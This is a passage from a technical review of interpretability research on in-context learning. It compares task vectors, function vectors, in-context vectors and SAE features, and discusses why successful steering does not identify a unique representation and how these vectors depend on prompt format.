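Broader benchmarks show whether methods succeed on the same tasks. Saglam and colleagues tested task vectors, function vectors and in-context vectors in GPT-J on 15 language tasks. Across the tasks, their zero-shot scores correlate at 0.93 between task and function vectors, 0.94 between function and in-context vectors, and 0.90 between task and in-context vectors. All three did best at naming the country where a landmark is located (61–70%) and worst at classifying sentiment (0–5%).

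These high correlations have at least two possible explanations. The methods may find the same representation, which is clearer for some tasks than for others. Or some tasks may need only a slight push towards the right kind of answer, which many different vectors could give. The vector that Saglam and colleagues trained to produce correct answers also has a correlation of 0.83 with the function vector. This result fits both explanations, since both vectors are sums of head outputs.

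Some tasks are exceptions. Accuracy at identifying the instrument a musician plays was 30.1% with the task vector and 11.3% with the function vector. The function vector was better for picking out place names in a sentence, where its accuracy was 37.9%, compared with 27.2% for the task vector. The correlations might be lower across a wider range of tasks. Saglam's benchmark, for example, has no tasks like changing the tone of a text, on which Brumley and colleagues found that in-context vectors did better.

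Task vectors and function vectors performed very differently on the eight text-classification benchmarks that Kwon and colleagues used, which included sorting news stories by topic and identifying hate speech.

| Average accuracy | 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 | 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 59.2% | 63.5% |
| Function vector | 60.0% | 66.8% |
| Task vector | 69.4% | 70.8% |
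| Kwon and colleagues' fitted vector | 79.5% | 75.5% |
| Examples in the prompt | 83.0% | 82.7% |

In Llama 2, the task vector provided 43% of the improvement that examples give, and the function vector provided 4%. In Llama 3.1, the function vector did slightly better, but three quarters of its gain came from a single question-classification benchmark. The order reversed when Kwon and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 numerical regression problems. On linear regression, the mean squared error was 5.23 with the function vector, 5.97 with the task vector and 3.97 with examples in the prompt. So neither method is simply a better or worse way of measuring the same thing.

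Kwon and colleagues' own vector has the highest accuracy in the table after examples, but it isn't a fixed representation of a task. They fit a matrix W that predicts how examples would change the model's final hidden state for a given query x:

v(x) = W h(x)

where h(x) is the final hidden state without examples. Every query gets a different vector, and because it goes in at the last layer, no later layers remain to carry out the task. The vector must itself shift the model towards the right answer. A method can therefore come close to in-context learning on a benchmark without finding a representation that later layers use.

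### Missing comparisons

Taken together, these studies cover only some pairs of methods, and mostly compare accuracy.

| Pair | What researchers have compared | What these studies leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Task vectors and function vectors | Accuracy (Saglam and colleagues; Kwon and colleagues); token positions and difficult tasks (Li and colleagues) | Centred directions |
| Task vectors and in-context vectors | Accuracy (Saglam and colleagues) | Directions, heads and layers, token positions |
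| Function vectors and in-context vectors | Accuracy (Brumley and colleagues; Saglam and colleagues) | Directions, heads and layers, token positions |
| Task vectors and SAE features | Steering, using features found from averaged task vectors (Kharlapenko and colleagues) | A comparison with features selected independently |
| Function vectors and SAE features | No direct comparison | All five kinds of agreement |
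| In-context vectors and SAE features | No direct comparison | All five kinds of agreement |

Other researchers may have filled some of these gaps, but none of the studies that present the methods as agreeing cites a comparison of all four.

Comparing function vectors with SAE features should be feasible, since Adler and colleagues built function vectors for antonyms, capital cities and translation in Gemma 2 2B, which also has public SAEs. Researchers could compare the antonym function vector with the antonym feature's decoder direction, without using the encoder, and centre both using the vectors and features for other tasks.

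## Why successful steering does not single out a representation

Even a careful comparison of the antonym function vector with the antonym feature would be hard to interpret. The two could affect the model in the same way even if they pointed in different directions or contained different information.

A steering or patching test shows how the later layers respond to a vector, and controls can make the result more specific. If an antonym vector works and a random vector of the same length doesn't, the antonym vector is doing more than disturbing the model. But the test measures the effect of the whole vector, so it doesn't show which part causes the effect, or whether the model produces that part itself when its prompt contains examples.

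### Many vectors with one effect

Suppose that a hidden state has three coordinates and the output depends only on the first, so that y = h₁. Adding (1, 0, 0) to the state raises y by 1. Adding (1, 5, 0) also raises y by 1, because the second coordinate makes no difference. The cosine between the two vectors is

cos = 1 / (1 × √26) ≈ 0.20

The vector (1, −5, 0) also has the same effect, and its cosine with (1, 5, 0) is (1 − 25)/26, or about −0.92. Two vectors can therefore have the same effect while pointing in almost opposite directions.

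A language model has thousands of coordinates, and its output is a list of scores, called logits, with one for each possible next token. For a small change to the hidden state, the new logits are approximately

o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

where J, the Jacobian, is a matrix that records how strongly each logit responds to each coordinate. The null space of J is the set of vectors v₀ with Jv₀ = 0. Adding one of them to a steering vector changes nothing in this approximation, since J(v + v₀) = Jv. In the example, the null space contains every vector whose first coordinate is zero.

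*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) concludes that infinitely many steering vectors produce the same outputs, so the outputs can't single out one of them. This result assumes that the later layers are smooth enough for a linear approximation, that the prompts are varied enough to produce distinguishable activations, and that at least some changes to the hidden state affect the output.

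These assumptions don't guarantee that a null space exists. A model has more possible next tokens than hidden coordinates, so its logits could respond at least slightly to every direction. J also varies from prompt to prompt, and v₀ has to be in its null space for every prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath therefore add the empirical claim that the outputs respond to only a small number of directions.

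Venkatesh and Kurapath's measurements give this claim limited support. They collected activations for 200 prompts and counted the directions along which the activations varied appreciably. They found about 60 out of 4,096 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 116–139 out of 2,048 in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, and they treat the rest as the null space. But pushing the state along a direction in which activations rarely vary may still affect the output strongly. Also, if each prompt contributed one state, 200 prompts could not have revealed more than 200 directions. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify that their estimate matches the null space of J.

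Their behavioural experiments are more informative. For five traits, such as formality and politeness, they built a steering vector from the average difference between 50 pairs of contrasting prompts. They added a random perpendicular vector to it and used classifiers to score the resulting text for the trait. They measured the change with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Averaged over ten random vectors and all five traits, d was 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. Researchers conventionally regard anything below 0.2 as negligible. But when they compared several kinds of prompt, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, which they attribute to noisy classifiers.

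In Qwen, a perpendicular vector as long as the steering vector changed the logits 85–105% as much. Most of these vectors were therefore not in the null space, and they changed the output in ways the classifiers did not detect. This finding is weaker than the mathematical result, but it may matter more for task vectors, because accuracy is as coarse a measure as the classifiers.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also extracted a second vector for each trait, using PCA on the same prompts. Its cosine with the first vector ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet steering with either vector gave similar classifier scores, with d always below 0.27. This comparison resembles the one between in-context vectors, which use PCA, and methods that average activations. The result for sentiment in Llama, where the cosine was −0.54, calls for some caution because two vectors that both had little effect on sentiment would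 also pass a test of equivalence. Ruling this out would require comparing the text steered by each vector with unsteered text.

Nadaf cites an earlier finding of over 800 nearly orthogonal vectors that each made a model write code. An optimisation procedure produced them one at a time, training each new vector to recreate the original vector's effect on a later layer while keeping it orthogonal to all the previous ones. The new vectors were almost three times as long as the original and stopped working when scaled down to its length.

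The three-coordinate example shows why perpendicular vectors have to be longer. The vectors (1, 1.41, 0), (1, −0.71, 1.22) and (1, −0.71, −1.22) are perpendicular to one another, and each raises y by 1. Each has length √3, whereas (1, 0, 0) has the same effect with length 1. In general, if the effect is linear, k perpendicular vectors of equal length that all have the same effect must be at least √k times as long as the shortest vector that has it. For 800 vectors, that factor is about 28.

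The actual vectors were only three times as long as the original. A linear effect could explain this if most of the original's length had no effect, making it about ten times longer than necessary. Otherwise the later layers must respond nonlinearly, turning quite different inputs into similar internal states.

Equal steering effects are not evidence that two extraction methods found the same representation. Task vectors and function vectors could reach the same accuracy because they share a component, or because they influence the answer in different ways that produce the same test result.

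Second, a low cosine between two vectors does not rule out a shared representation. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, extracted vectors for the same behaviours with seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in distinct directions but performed similarly, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. Likewise, the nearly orthogonal "task vector" and "shot vector" from the earlier graph-walking task could affect later layers in the same way. One could test this by adding each vector separately and comparing the changes in a later hidden state. In the three-coordinate example, those are the changes in y, which are identical.

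### Steering when the answer is unreadable

Since a steering test does not reveal what a state contains, researchers also try to read the state directly. The ten cases in which Nadaf could steer a model but not read the answer depend on a reading method called the logit lens. It takes the hidden state at an intermediate layer and processes it as if it came from the last one:

logits at layer l = W · norm(hₗ) + b

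Here norm is the model's final normalisation step, which rescales the state, and W and b are the matrix and bias that produce its logits (many models have no b). The result shows which token the model would predict if it stopped at layer l. A common worry about probes is that they learn the task themselves, but the lens can't do this because it needs no training.

On Nadaf's unsteered prompts, a task passed if the correct token ranked in the lens's top ten at the best layer for more than 10% of inputs. One of the largest gaps between steering and the lens was for capital cities in the base version of Llama 3.1. Adding a vector at layer 4 gave 88% accuracy, but the capital ranked in the lens's top ten for only 5.6% of countries.

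However, these two figures measure different things. Nadaf counted steering on capitals as successful if the correct city appeared anywhere in the next five tokens. The lens result counted as correct only if the first token of the answer was identified as the next token. A model that continues with "the city of Paris" passes the steering test but may fail the lens test.

Another of Nadaf's results suggests that this difference matters. When Nadaf applied the lens to steered runs on capitals, the correct token was in the top ten at most 7.8% of the time at any layer. At the last layer, the lens gives the model's own next-token prediction. So if those readings included the last layer, as the unsteered ones did, most of the correct answers probably didn't begin with the token that Nadaf checked for. The scoring is also lenient for the task of giving a word's first letter, which accounts for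 three of the ten cases, because a single letter can easily appear in the output by accident.

The lens can also miss information that is present in another form. Nadaf first tried to correct for differences between layers by rescaling and shifting each coordinate, but this closed only one of the ten gaps. The nonlinear probe, a small neural network, closed five. To rule out guesswork, Nadaf trained a control probe on the same states with the answers shuffled, and required the real probe to do better by at least 5 percentage points. For first letters in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2, the correct letter was in the real probe's top ten for 91% of words, compared with 35% for the control.

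Three of the five remaining cases involve naming the typical colour of an object. There are so few common colours that the control probe's top ten included the right one 88–99% of the time across the six models. The real probe had almost no room to do better, so its failure is uninformative. In the other two cases, first letters in base Llama and synonyms in instruction-tuned Mistral, the probe had a reasonable chance of finding the answer but did not.

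Even in those two cases, the state may encode the task without the answer. For example, it could encode an instruction to translate a word into French without encoding the French word. The lens and Nadaf's probe both test for the answer. A task classifier tests for the instruction, and Li and colleagues found that it can succeed even at tokens that yield no working task vector.

Nadaf's unsteered prompts would be a poor test of task decoding because a classifier could identify the task from the wording alone. The prompts name the task, as in "The opposite of {X} is", and no two tasks share a template.

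Nadaf concludes that the vectors encode instructions for a computation rather than answers. The main evidence comes from applying the lens to the vectors. Even for vectors that steered with over 90% accuracy, the 50 highest-scoring tokens were mostly fragments unrelated to the task. On average, only 0.3–3.5% of them were correct outputs, depending on the model.

This counts against the simplest alternative, in which the vector directly raises the logits of likely answers. It is weaker evidence that the vector encodes an instruction, because a vector could make the middle layers favour a type of word without resembling any of those words. And if much of a vector is inert, as the non-identifiability result allows, the lens would still convert the inert part into tokens that look like nonsense.

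### Pathways that are normally dormant

An intervention can also produce the right behaviour by a route that the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x) and y = 2h₂ + h₃

The first unit varies with the input but is causally disconnected, because no later computation uses it. The second is dormant because it is always zero, although changing it would affect the output. Only the third unit carries the signal from the input to the output.

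The network's hidden state is (1, 0, 1) on x = 1 and (3, 0, 3) on x = 3. Patching only the third unit from the second run into the first gives (1, 0, 3) and an output of 3, as expected. Suppose a researcher instead patches along the direction (1, 1, 0), which combines the disconnected unit and the dormant one. The two original states differ by (2, 0, 2), and the part of this difference along (1, 1, 0) is (1, 1, 0) itself. The patched state is then (2, 1, 1), and the output is again 2 × 1 + 1 = 3.

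The output again matches the other input, but the patch left the third unit unchanged. It used the variation in the disconnected unit to switch on the dormant one, so the match can wrongly suggest that the researcher has found where the network stores x. Steering can switch on the dormant unit, which the network never uses, more directly: adding (0, 1, 0) raises the output by 2.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete a sentence that named two people, one of them twice, by giving the other person's name. The researchers trained a direction to carry information about the order of the names, searching within the hidden units of an MLP layer that earlier research had found to contribute little to the task.

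Patching this direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. Patching the entire MLP layer, which includes the direction, increased the preference by 8%. At least three quarters of the dimensions in that layer do not affect its output. When the researchers removed the part of their direction that lay in these dimensions, its effect fell to 13.5%. Most of the original effect therefore depended on a part of the direction that does not affect the layer's output.

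Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) note in *Whose Effect Is It?* that Wu and colleagues dispute this interpretation. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels in their three-unit network are somewhat arbitrary, since rotating the hidden layer's coordinates makes the misleading direction the one that carries the signal and the other two the disconnected and dormant directions. They argue that this objection works less well for real models, where the rotation would have to mix the activations of separate components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream.

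They also argue that interventions on the residual stream are less prone to the illusion. All four extraction methods intervene there, so the GPT-2 result does not directly apply to them.

### Averaged activations and optimised vectors

Another reply is that most of these vectors come from activations that the model produces naturally. By definition, the model's states have nearly the same value along a dormant direction d, whatever the prompt. If h̄₁ and h̄₂ are the average states for two sets of prompts, then

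d · (h̄₁ − h̄₂) ≈ 0

and a vector made by subtracting one average from the other contains almost nothing of d. An optimised vector has no such protection, because training favours whatever changes the output most.

In the three-unit network, subtracting the average state for small inputs from the average for large ones gives a multiple of (1, 0, 1). Adding this vector changes the output only through the third unit, the one the network uses. If researchers instead optimised a vector of fixed length to raise the output, they would get a multiple of (0, 2, 1), and four fifths of its effect would come from the dormant unit.

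The averaged vector is also imperfect, because its first coordinate belongs to the disconnected unit and has no effect. Using natural activations therefore helps with dormant pathways but not with non-identifiability. The cosine between the two vectors is only 0.32, although both act partly through the third unit.

Tanyel and Ayvaz provide evidence from 90 tasks and 14 language models with up to 32 billion parameters. They studied a method that learns a direction by training, the same one Makelov and colleagues used on GPT-2. They measured it against the effect of patching the whole state, which involves no training and transfers only what the model computed. At the last state before the output, patching the whole state has exactly the same effect as changing the input.

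On a movie-review task in the smallest Qwen2.5 model, the learned direction moved the answer three times as far as the whole state did. The effects of a state's perpendicular parts add up approximately to the effect of the whole, so if one part has a larger effect than the whole, the rest must push the answer in the opposite direction. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the direction to match the natural effect instead of to make the desired answer more likely.

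They also prove that a direction found by subtracting averages has the same effect as the whole state, to a first approximation. The proof assumes that every pair of inputs changes the state along one common direction, which may not hold for a complicated task. Still, the result supports the view that averaging is less likely than optimisation to exaggerate an effect.

Their result concerns patching, however, which moves the state only as far as natural inputs differ. With steering, researchers choose the strength, and Nadaf tried strengths up to five times the natural difference. A large enough addition can push the state outside its usual range, even along a direction the model uses.

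The four methods differ in how likely they are to activate dormant pathways. Task vectors are probably the least likely to do so, because Hendel's procedure patches in a complete state that the model produced without intervention on another prompt, though that state may not fit the tokens around it. Function vectors are averages of the selected heads' natural outputs, not differences, so they include whatever those heads contribute on every prompt, including any constant value along a dormant direction. Adding a function vector to an existing state can roughly double that contribution.

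In-context vectors are built from differences in activations, but those differences come from texts that already contain an answer. A direction that separates "slow" from a random string varies naturally across those texts, yet it could be inactive when the model works from examples. SAE features that survive task vector cleaning are the most open to this objection, because the procedure optimises their weights to produce correct answers.

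## How far the vectors depend on the form of the prompt

Averaging natural activations reduces the risk of exploiting dormant pathways, but an averaged vector still contains whatever its source prompts have in common, such as an arrow or the expectation of an English word. Researchers can check for this by applying a vector to prompts with a different layout, or by extracting vectors for one task from several layouts and comparing them. Function vectors usually work on new layouts, but vectors extracted for the same task from different layouts can look almost unrelated.

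### Applying a function vector to new prompts

Todd and colleagues took their function vectors from prompts with "Q:" and "A:" and added them to prompts in 20 other layouts, including "question: … answer: …", "In: … Out: …", "x: … f(x): …" and a plain arrow. Across their six main tasks, the vectors raised GPT-J's average zero-shot accuracy from 6.2% to 40.0%. With shuffled examples in the prompt, accuracy rose from 32.3% to 76.2%.

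The same vectors had reached 57.5% and 90.8% in the original layout, so changing the layout lowered the scores by about 15 to 18 percentage points. Todd and colleagues describe the results as similar but more variable. The standard deviation for zero-shot prompts was 16.7 points, compared with 1.7 in the original layout, so some combinations of task and layout probably scored much lower than the average.

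The researchers also tested the antonym vector in ordinary sentences, using *The word "x", means* and four other openings. GPT-J produced the antonym 46.0–67.7% of the time with the vector, compared with 0–2.7% without it. Even when the opening was "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", the model produced the antonym 52.7% of the time with the vector, so the vector can override the meaning of the prompt. The scoring was more generous than in the zero-shot tests, because an answer counted if the antonym appeared anywhere in the next five tokens. The researchers also added the vector again at each new token.

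The English-to-French vector sometimes did more than translate one word. With the vector added, GPT-J completed "The word 'link' can be understood as a synonym for" with the French word "lien" and then continued in French. Todd and colleagues take this as a sign that the vector captured more than the original task. The vector may push the model towards French in general, and adding it at every token would reinforce that push.

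These tests cover many wordings but only a narrow range of formats. All 20 layouts give an input, then a marker, then a short free answer, with no list of options or statement of the task in words. The vectors all came from a single layout, so the tests can't show whether another layout would have yielded the same vector. Nadaf also varied the layout used for extraction, taking a vector from each of eight templates per task and testing it on the other seven.

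### Choosing heads by what they treat as similar

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, made larger changes to the format. They studied seven relations between words, which they call concepts: antonyms, synonyms, categories (apple → fruit), causes and effects (rain → wet), translation, past tenses and plurals. Each concept appeared in three formats:

- open-ended questions in English, with five examples
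- open-ended questions in French or Spanish, with five examples
- multiple-choice questions in English, with three examples, four options and a letter as the answer

Each combination had 50 prompts, for a total of 1,050. The models were the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5.

To build function vectors, Opiełka and colleagues ranked attention heads by AIE, as in the original method, but averaged the effects over all three formats. They then ranked the heads again using representational similarity analysis (RSA), a technique from neuroscience that compares two systems by what each treats as similar. For one head, it works as follows:

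1. Record the head's output at the final token of every prompt.
2. Compute the cosine between the outputs for every pair of prompts. This gives a similarity matrix S.
3. Make a second matrix D, with a 1 for each pair of prompts that share a concept and a 0 for every other pair, regardless of format.
4. Compute Spearman's rank correlation ρ between the entries of S and D, counting each pair once.

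The head's score is

RSA(aₗⱼ) = ρ(Sₗⱼ, D)

A head scores higher when its outputs are more similar for prompts that share a concept than for prompts that don't. Suppose there are four prompts, an open-ended and a multiple-choice one for antonyms and the same for plurals. They form six pairs, two of which share a concept. If a head's outputs have a cosine of 0.8 for those two pairs and 0.1 for the other four, its score is 1. If the cosine is instead 0.8 for the two pairs that share a *format* and 0.1 for the rest, the score is −0.5, even if the head is essential for answering the questions.

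The full experiment has 550,725 pairs, of which about 14% share a concept. Two thirds of those pairs combine different formats, so a head that recognises antonyms only in open-ended questions can't score very highly.

A concept vector is the sum of the outputs of the heads with the highest RSA scores. This ranking doesn't use the model's answers, but it still uses activations from the final token.

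### Function vectors group by format

In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, function vectors from the same type of question had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, whatever the concept. Function vectors for the same concept were nearly perpendicular when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple choice. Concept vectors grouped by concept across all three formats, though the type of question still had some effect, with an average cosine similarity of 0.55 within each type. Some of this contrast was inevitable because Opiełka and colleagues chose the concept heads for grouping these formats together.

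The multiple-choice prompts asked for a letter and the others for a word, but this difference doesn't fully explain why the function vectors grouped by format. The vectors still did so when the researchers had the model answer multiple-choice questions with the word itself. The researchers also looked separately at three heads that ranked in the top ten for every format. Among multiple-choice prompts, the outputs of these heads distinguished one concept from another, but their outputs for the same concept were again nearly perpendicular between multiple-choice and open-ended prompts.

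Opiełka and colleagues conclude that a function vector encodes something like "antonym in multiple-choice format". They reason that if the heads also held a format-independent antonym direction, the cosine between formats should reveal it. But they use ordinary cosines, without centring, and these can hide a shared part. Suppose that the two antonym vectors are

v_open = c₁ + t and v_choice = c₂ + t

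where c₁ and c₂ are format parts of equal length, t is an identical antonym part, and all three are perpendicular. Suppose also that other concepts have task parts of the same length as t, perpendicular to it and to the format parts. Two vectors for different concepts in the same format then share only the format part, and their cosine is

‖c‖² / (‖c‖² + ‖t‖²) = 0.90

where ‖c‖ is the length of either format part. The cosine between the two antonym vectors is

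‖t‖² / (‖c‖² + ‖t‖²) = 0.10

Function vectors from different prompt formats can look almost unrelated even if they contain exactly the same task part. The reported cosines show that format dominates the vectors, but they don't rule out a smaller part that stays the same across formats. Subtracting each format's average over the seven concepts before comparing the vectors would help to find that part.

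### Whether the causal heads are also the concept heads

The two rankings shared none of their top five heads in any model, and between zero and four of their top 20. The lists become more similar further down. Of the top 100 heads, 28 were the same in the smaller Llama and 6 in the larger one, compared with about 10 and 2 expected by chance. The heads that matter most for the answer are therefore different from those that group concepts most consistently, though the two properties are somewhat related.

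A causal ranking might favour format-specific heads simply because researchers normally patch activations between prompts of the same format. To check this, Opiełka and colleagues averaged activations over intact prompts in one format and patched the averages into corrupted prompts in another. The table gives the results for the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

| Format of the intact prompts | Format of the corrupted prompts | Largest AIE of any head | Top five heads shared with the function vector | Top five heads shared with the concept vector |
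|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | English | 0.41 | 4 | 0 |
| Multiple choice | English | 0.23 | 3 | 0 |
| English | French | 0.22 | 4 | 0 |
| Multiple choice | French | 0.12 | 4 | 0 |
| English | Multiple choice | 0.02 | 2 | 0 |
| French | Multiple choice | 0.01 | 1 | 0 |

The concept heads never appear, so patching within a single format does not explain why the causal ranking missed them. The last two rows are weak evidence because no head had much effect on multiple-choice prompts, and rankings of tiny effects are unreliable.

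The second row of the table is also relevant to the cosines, because it suggests that the heads' outputs for multiple-choice and open-ended prompts may have something in common. Activations from multiple-choice prompts restored the correct answer to open-ended questions, with more than half the effect of activations from French prompts. Some of this effect could come from a general signal to answer the question, so patching in activations for a different concept would show how much of it is specific to the task.

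### Steering with vectors from other formats

Opiełka and colleagues tested steering on ambiguous prompts, each with three examples of one concept and two of English-to-French translation. Without steering, the models tended to translate the next word. The researchers then added a vector for the non-translation concept at the final token.

In one prompt the word was "salty". Without steering, the larger Llama gave 49% probability to the start of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". The next table shows which tokens gained the most probability when the researchers added an antonym vector.

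| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet" (+56 points) | "sweet" (+49) |
| Open-ended, French | "su" (+31) and "dou" (+27) | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple choice | An opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

"Su" and "dou" are presumably the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", two French words for "sweet". The function vector from French prompts therefore encoded both the relation and the language. The function vector from multiple-choice prompts mainly promoted the opening bracket of an answer such as "(d)", while the matching concept vector still promoted the antonym.

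The language signal seems to be quite general. Function vectors from Spanish prompts raised the probability of French translations almost as much as vectors from French prompts did, although the Spanish prompts contained no French. This effect was substantial only in the two larger models.

Concept vectors were more consistent across formats than function vectors, but usually weaker when the vector came from open-ended English prompts. They also had little effect on zero-shot prompts. The examples in an ambiguous antonym prompt include three antonym pairs, so a concept vector may strengthen a relation the model has already picked up without being able to introduce it. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that function vectors are needed to start a task and that concept vectors can adjust it once it is present.

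Another experiment supports this reading. It used ambiguous prompts that mixed Spanish antonyms with Spanish-to-English translation. Concept vectors from *English* antonym prompts pushed the model towards the Spanish antonym, such as "muerto" (dead) for "vivo" (alive). A vector that encoded "English antonym" should have favoured an English word. The model seems to have taken the relation from the concept vector and the language from the prompt.

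All these results depend on strong interventions, with the vector scaled to 10 or 15 times its natural size, which may push the hidden state well outside its usual range. The researchers tried several strengths and numbers of heads, and for each model kept the combination with the best average effect on antonym prompts across formats. Because they tuned the settings on antonyms, the "salty" example probably shows the method at its best.

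### Whether the model needs the concept heads

Opiełka and colleagues suggest two ways the two kinds of head might relate. Concept heads could detect the task, and function-vector heads could then carry it out. This resembles the link Kharlapenko and colleagues found between detection and execution features, although their detection features are active on the examples' output words, while RSA used outputs from the final token. Alternatively, concept heads could be a backup that matters only when the main mechanism fails. Both kinds of head are in similar layers, which suggests they may work in parallel.

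In a follow-up, *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, an overlapping group (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026) tested how removing the concept heads affects accuracy on a different task, completing abstract sequences. For the pattern AAABAAA the next item is B, whether the items are English words, German words or symbols. In 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, they ranked heads by causal effect and by RSA, then removed more and more heads from the top of each list and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing random heads.

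Removing the causally ranked heads lowered performance by up to 42.6 percentage points more than removing random heads, and removing the concept heads lowered it by up to 20.7 points more. Over the first 30% of heads removed, removing concept heads hurt performance more than removing random heads in all 17 models. This qualifies the earlier conclusion that concept heads do not appear to drive performance. Patching tests one head at a time, so it can miss the effect of heads whose contributions overlap. Removing those heads together reveals it.

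But the loss for concept heads peaked only when 19.5% of all heads were removed, about 1,000 heads in the 70-billion-parameter Llama. A set that large probably includes some heads with strong causal effects. The random sets also did not match the ranked ones layer by layer, so the heads' locations could explain part of the difference.

The third ranking in the study used human brain data. Pinier and colleagues took electroencephalography (EEG) recordings of people solving the same kind of puzzle and measured how much the signals at the front of the head differed between each pair of the eight patterns. They then scored each attention head by how well its own differences between patterns matched the human ones. This is RSA with the EEG differences in place of the concept matrix.

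A head's resemblance to the brain signal was almost unrelated to its causal effect, with an average correlation of 0.02. The correlation between this resemblance and the concept score averaged 0.10 but ranged from −0.20 to 0.33 across models. Removing the most brain-like heads lowered performance by at most 12.8 points more than removing random ones. The brain measure is crude, since eight patterns give only 28 pairs to compare. Even so, this is another case where heads chosen by which inputs they represent similarly are not the ones the model most depends on.

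In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, Pinier and colleagues also removed 130 heads that attend to repeated items. The model's accuracy on the puzzles fell from 70.5% to 65.0%, but a classifier could still identify the pattern from the concept heads' outputs every time.

### Instructions instead of examples

The formats so far all demonstrate the task with examples. Davidson and colleagues compared such prompts with instructions, such as "Map a country to its capital city". An instruction has no answers to shuffle, so they needed a new kind of corrupted prompt. They replaced the instruction with a meaningless string of tokens to which the model assigned about the same probability, a passage from Wikipedia, or an instruction for another task. They then averaged each head's effect over the three versions.

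The resulting vectors raised zero-shot accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. Instructions and examples shared only 4 to 7 of their top 20 heads, but random selection would give an overlap of less than one, so the two sets are clearly related. In the shared heads, the activations for instructions and examples were more alike in later layers, which suggests that the processing of the two prompt types may partly converge.

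If the two vectors carried different information, adding both should work better than adding either alone, and in most models it did. But adding two vectors is also a stronger intervention, so Davidson and colleagues tried adding the same vector twice. This sometimes worked about as well as adding both, or better, though less often when they tested the vectors in a setting different from their source or added them at the best layer instead of a fixed one. So some of the benefit probably comes from different information and some from the stronger intervention, but nobody has measured how much comes from each.

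Davidson and colleagues also built mixed vectors by selecting heads with one form of prompt, instructions or examples, and averaging those heads' outputs on the other. Both kinds of mixed vector were less accurate than ordinary function vectors, but the kind that used heads selected with instructions usually did better. The researchers conclude that instructions rely on heads that also play a minor part in learning from examples, while the heads for examples are less useful for instructions.

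The comparison changes two things at once, however. The better mixture also has the outputs from examples, which may simply carry a stronger task signal. The separate measurements of causal effect are ambiguous too. These are the averages for the base version of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2:

| Heads selected with | Effect in prompts with examples | Effect in prompts with instructions |
|---|---|---|
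| Examples | 0.0139 | 0.0018 |
| Instructions | 0.0029 | 0.0036 |

In absolute terms, the instruction heads transfer better (0.0029 against 0.0018), as Davidson and colleagues report. But top heads have larger effects in prompts with examples to begin with. Relative to the heads selected for each kind of prompt, the example heads transfer better. They have 50% of the instruction heads' effect in prompts with instructions, whereas the instruction heads have 21% of the example heads' effect in prompts with examples. The other three models they tested show the same reversal. The data therefore support partial sharing in both directions, but which heads transfer better depends on the measure.

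Instruction vectors also generally work better in models trained to follow instructions than in their base versions. But when Davidson and colleagues added the trained versions' vectors to the base models, accuracy rose substantially in three cases. The later layers of a base model can thus respond to an instruction vector that the model does not readily produce, which is another reason not to treat successful steering with a vector as evidence that the model itself uses it.

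Davidson and colleagues' method did not find a common task representation, but they note that this doesn't prove none exists. They studied relatively small models and did not test whether task vectors show the same pattern.

### What remains of each claim

Vectors can transfer well between templates and still differ greatly between formats. A vector that combines "antonym" with "answer with an English word" will work in all 20 of the layouts that Todd and colleagues tried, because every antonym prompt calls for an English word next, so these tests don't reveal the format part. Its effect appears when the source and target formats require different kinds of answer, as when the multiple-choice vector produces a bracket after "salty".

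The steering claim therefore holds across a wide range of open-ended prompts, but not across formats in general. The information claim holds more broadly, since function-vector heads distinguish concepts within a format and the concept heads distinguish them across formats and languages.

For function vectors, the rule claim holds only in a weaker form, in which the vector represents the task together with the kind of answer the prompt calls for. Some theories of ICL assign a single vector a(f) to a task f, and Opiełka and colleagues therefore suggest replacing it with a(f, φ), which also depends on the format φ. The patching results are consistent with a component that is the same in every format, but researchers would have to isolate it before it could support the stronger claim.

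Concept vectors are better evidence than function vectors that models represent a relation independently of its format. The evidence that models use concept vectors is weaker, since it comes from removing large groups of heads in one type of puzzle. There is strong evidence that models use function-vector heads, but these heads depend heavily on format. No single vector has yet been shown to be both independent of format and used by the model.

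Agreement between the extraction methods doesn't show that the vectors represent a task independently of its answer format. The few-shot prompts used to extract task vectors, function vectors and SAE task features differ in layout, but nearly all of them call for a short free-form answer right after a marker. The methods would therefore agree equally well whether their vectors represented "antonym" or "antonym as a free-form answer".

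## Whether the vectors encode a rule, an answer vocabulary or an example

Even if every prompt had the same format, a vector could steer a model towards correct answers without encoding the rule that produces them. It might encode only what kind of word should come next, or it might act as a worked example that the later layers still have to use to infer the task.

### Answer vocabulary

The simplest alternative explanation is that a vector for capital cities encodes little more than "answer with a city", and the model gets "Paris" from its knowledge of France. Todd and colleagues looked for an answer vocabulary of this kind by decoding their function vectors with the logit lens. For most tasks, the most probable tokens were possible answers.

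They then tested whether these tokens account for the vector's effect. For each task, they kept the 100 most probable tokens and searched for a new vector that decodes to the same probabilities:

v̂ = the vector v that minimises CE(Q₁₀₀, D(v))

Here D is the decoding step, Q₁₀₀ is the original vector's distribution restricted to the 100 tokens, and CE is the cross-entropy, which is lowest when the two distributions match. The first test added the rebuilt vector to zero-shot prompts in GPT-J, and the second did the same with vectors rebuilt from all 50,000 or so tokens.

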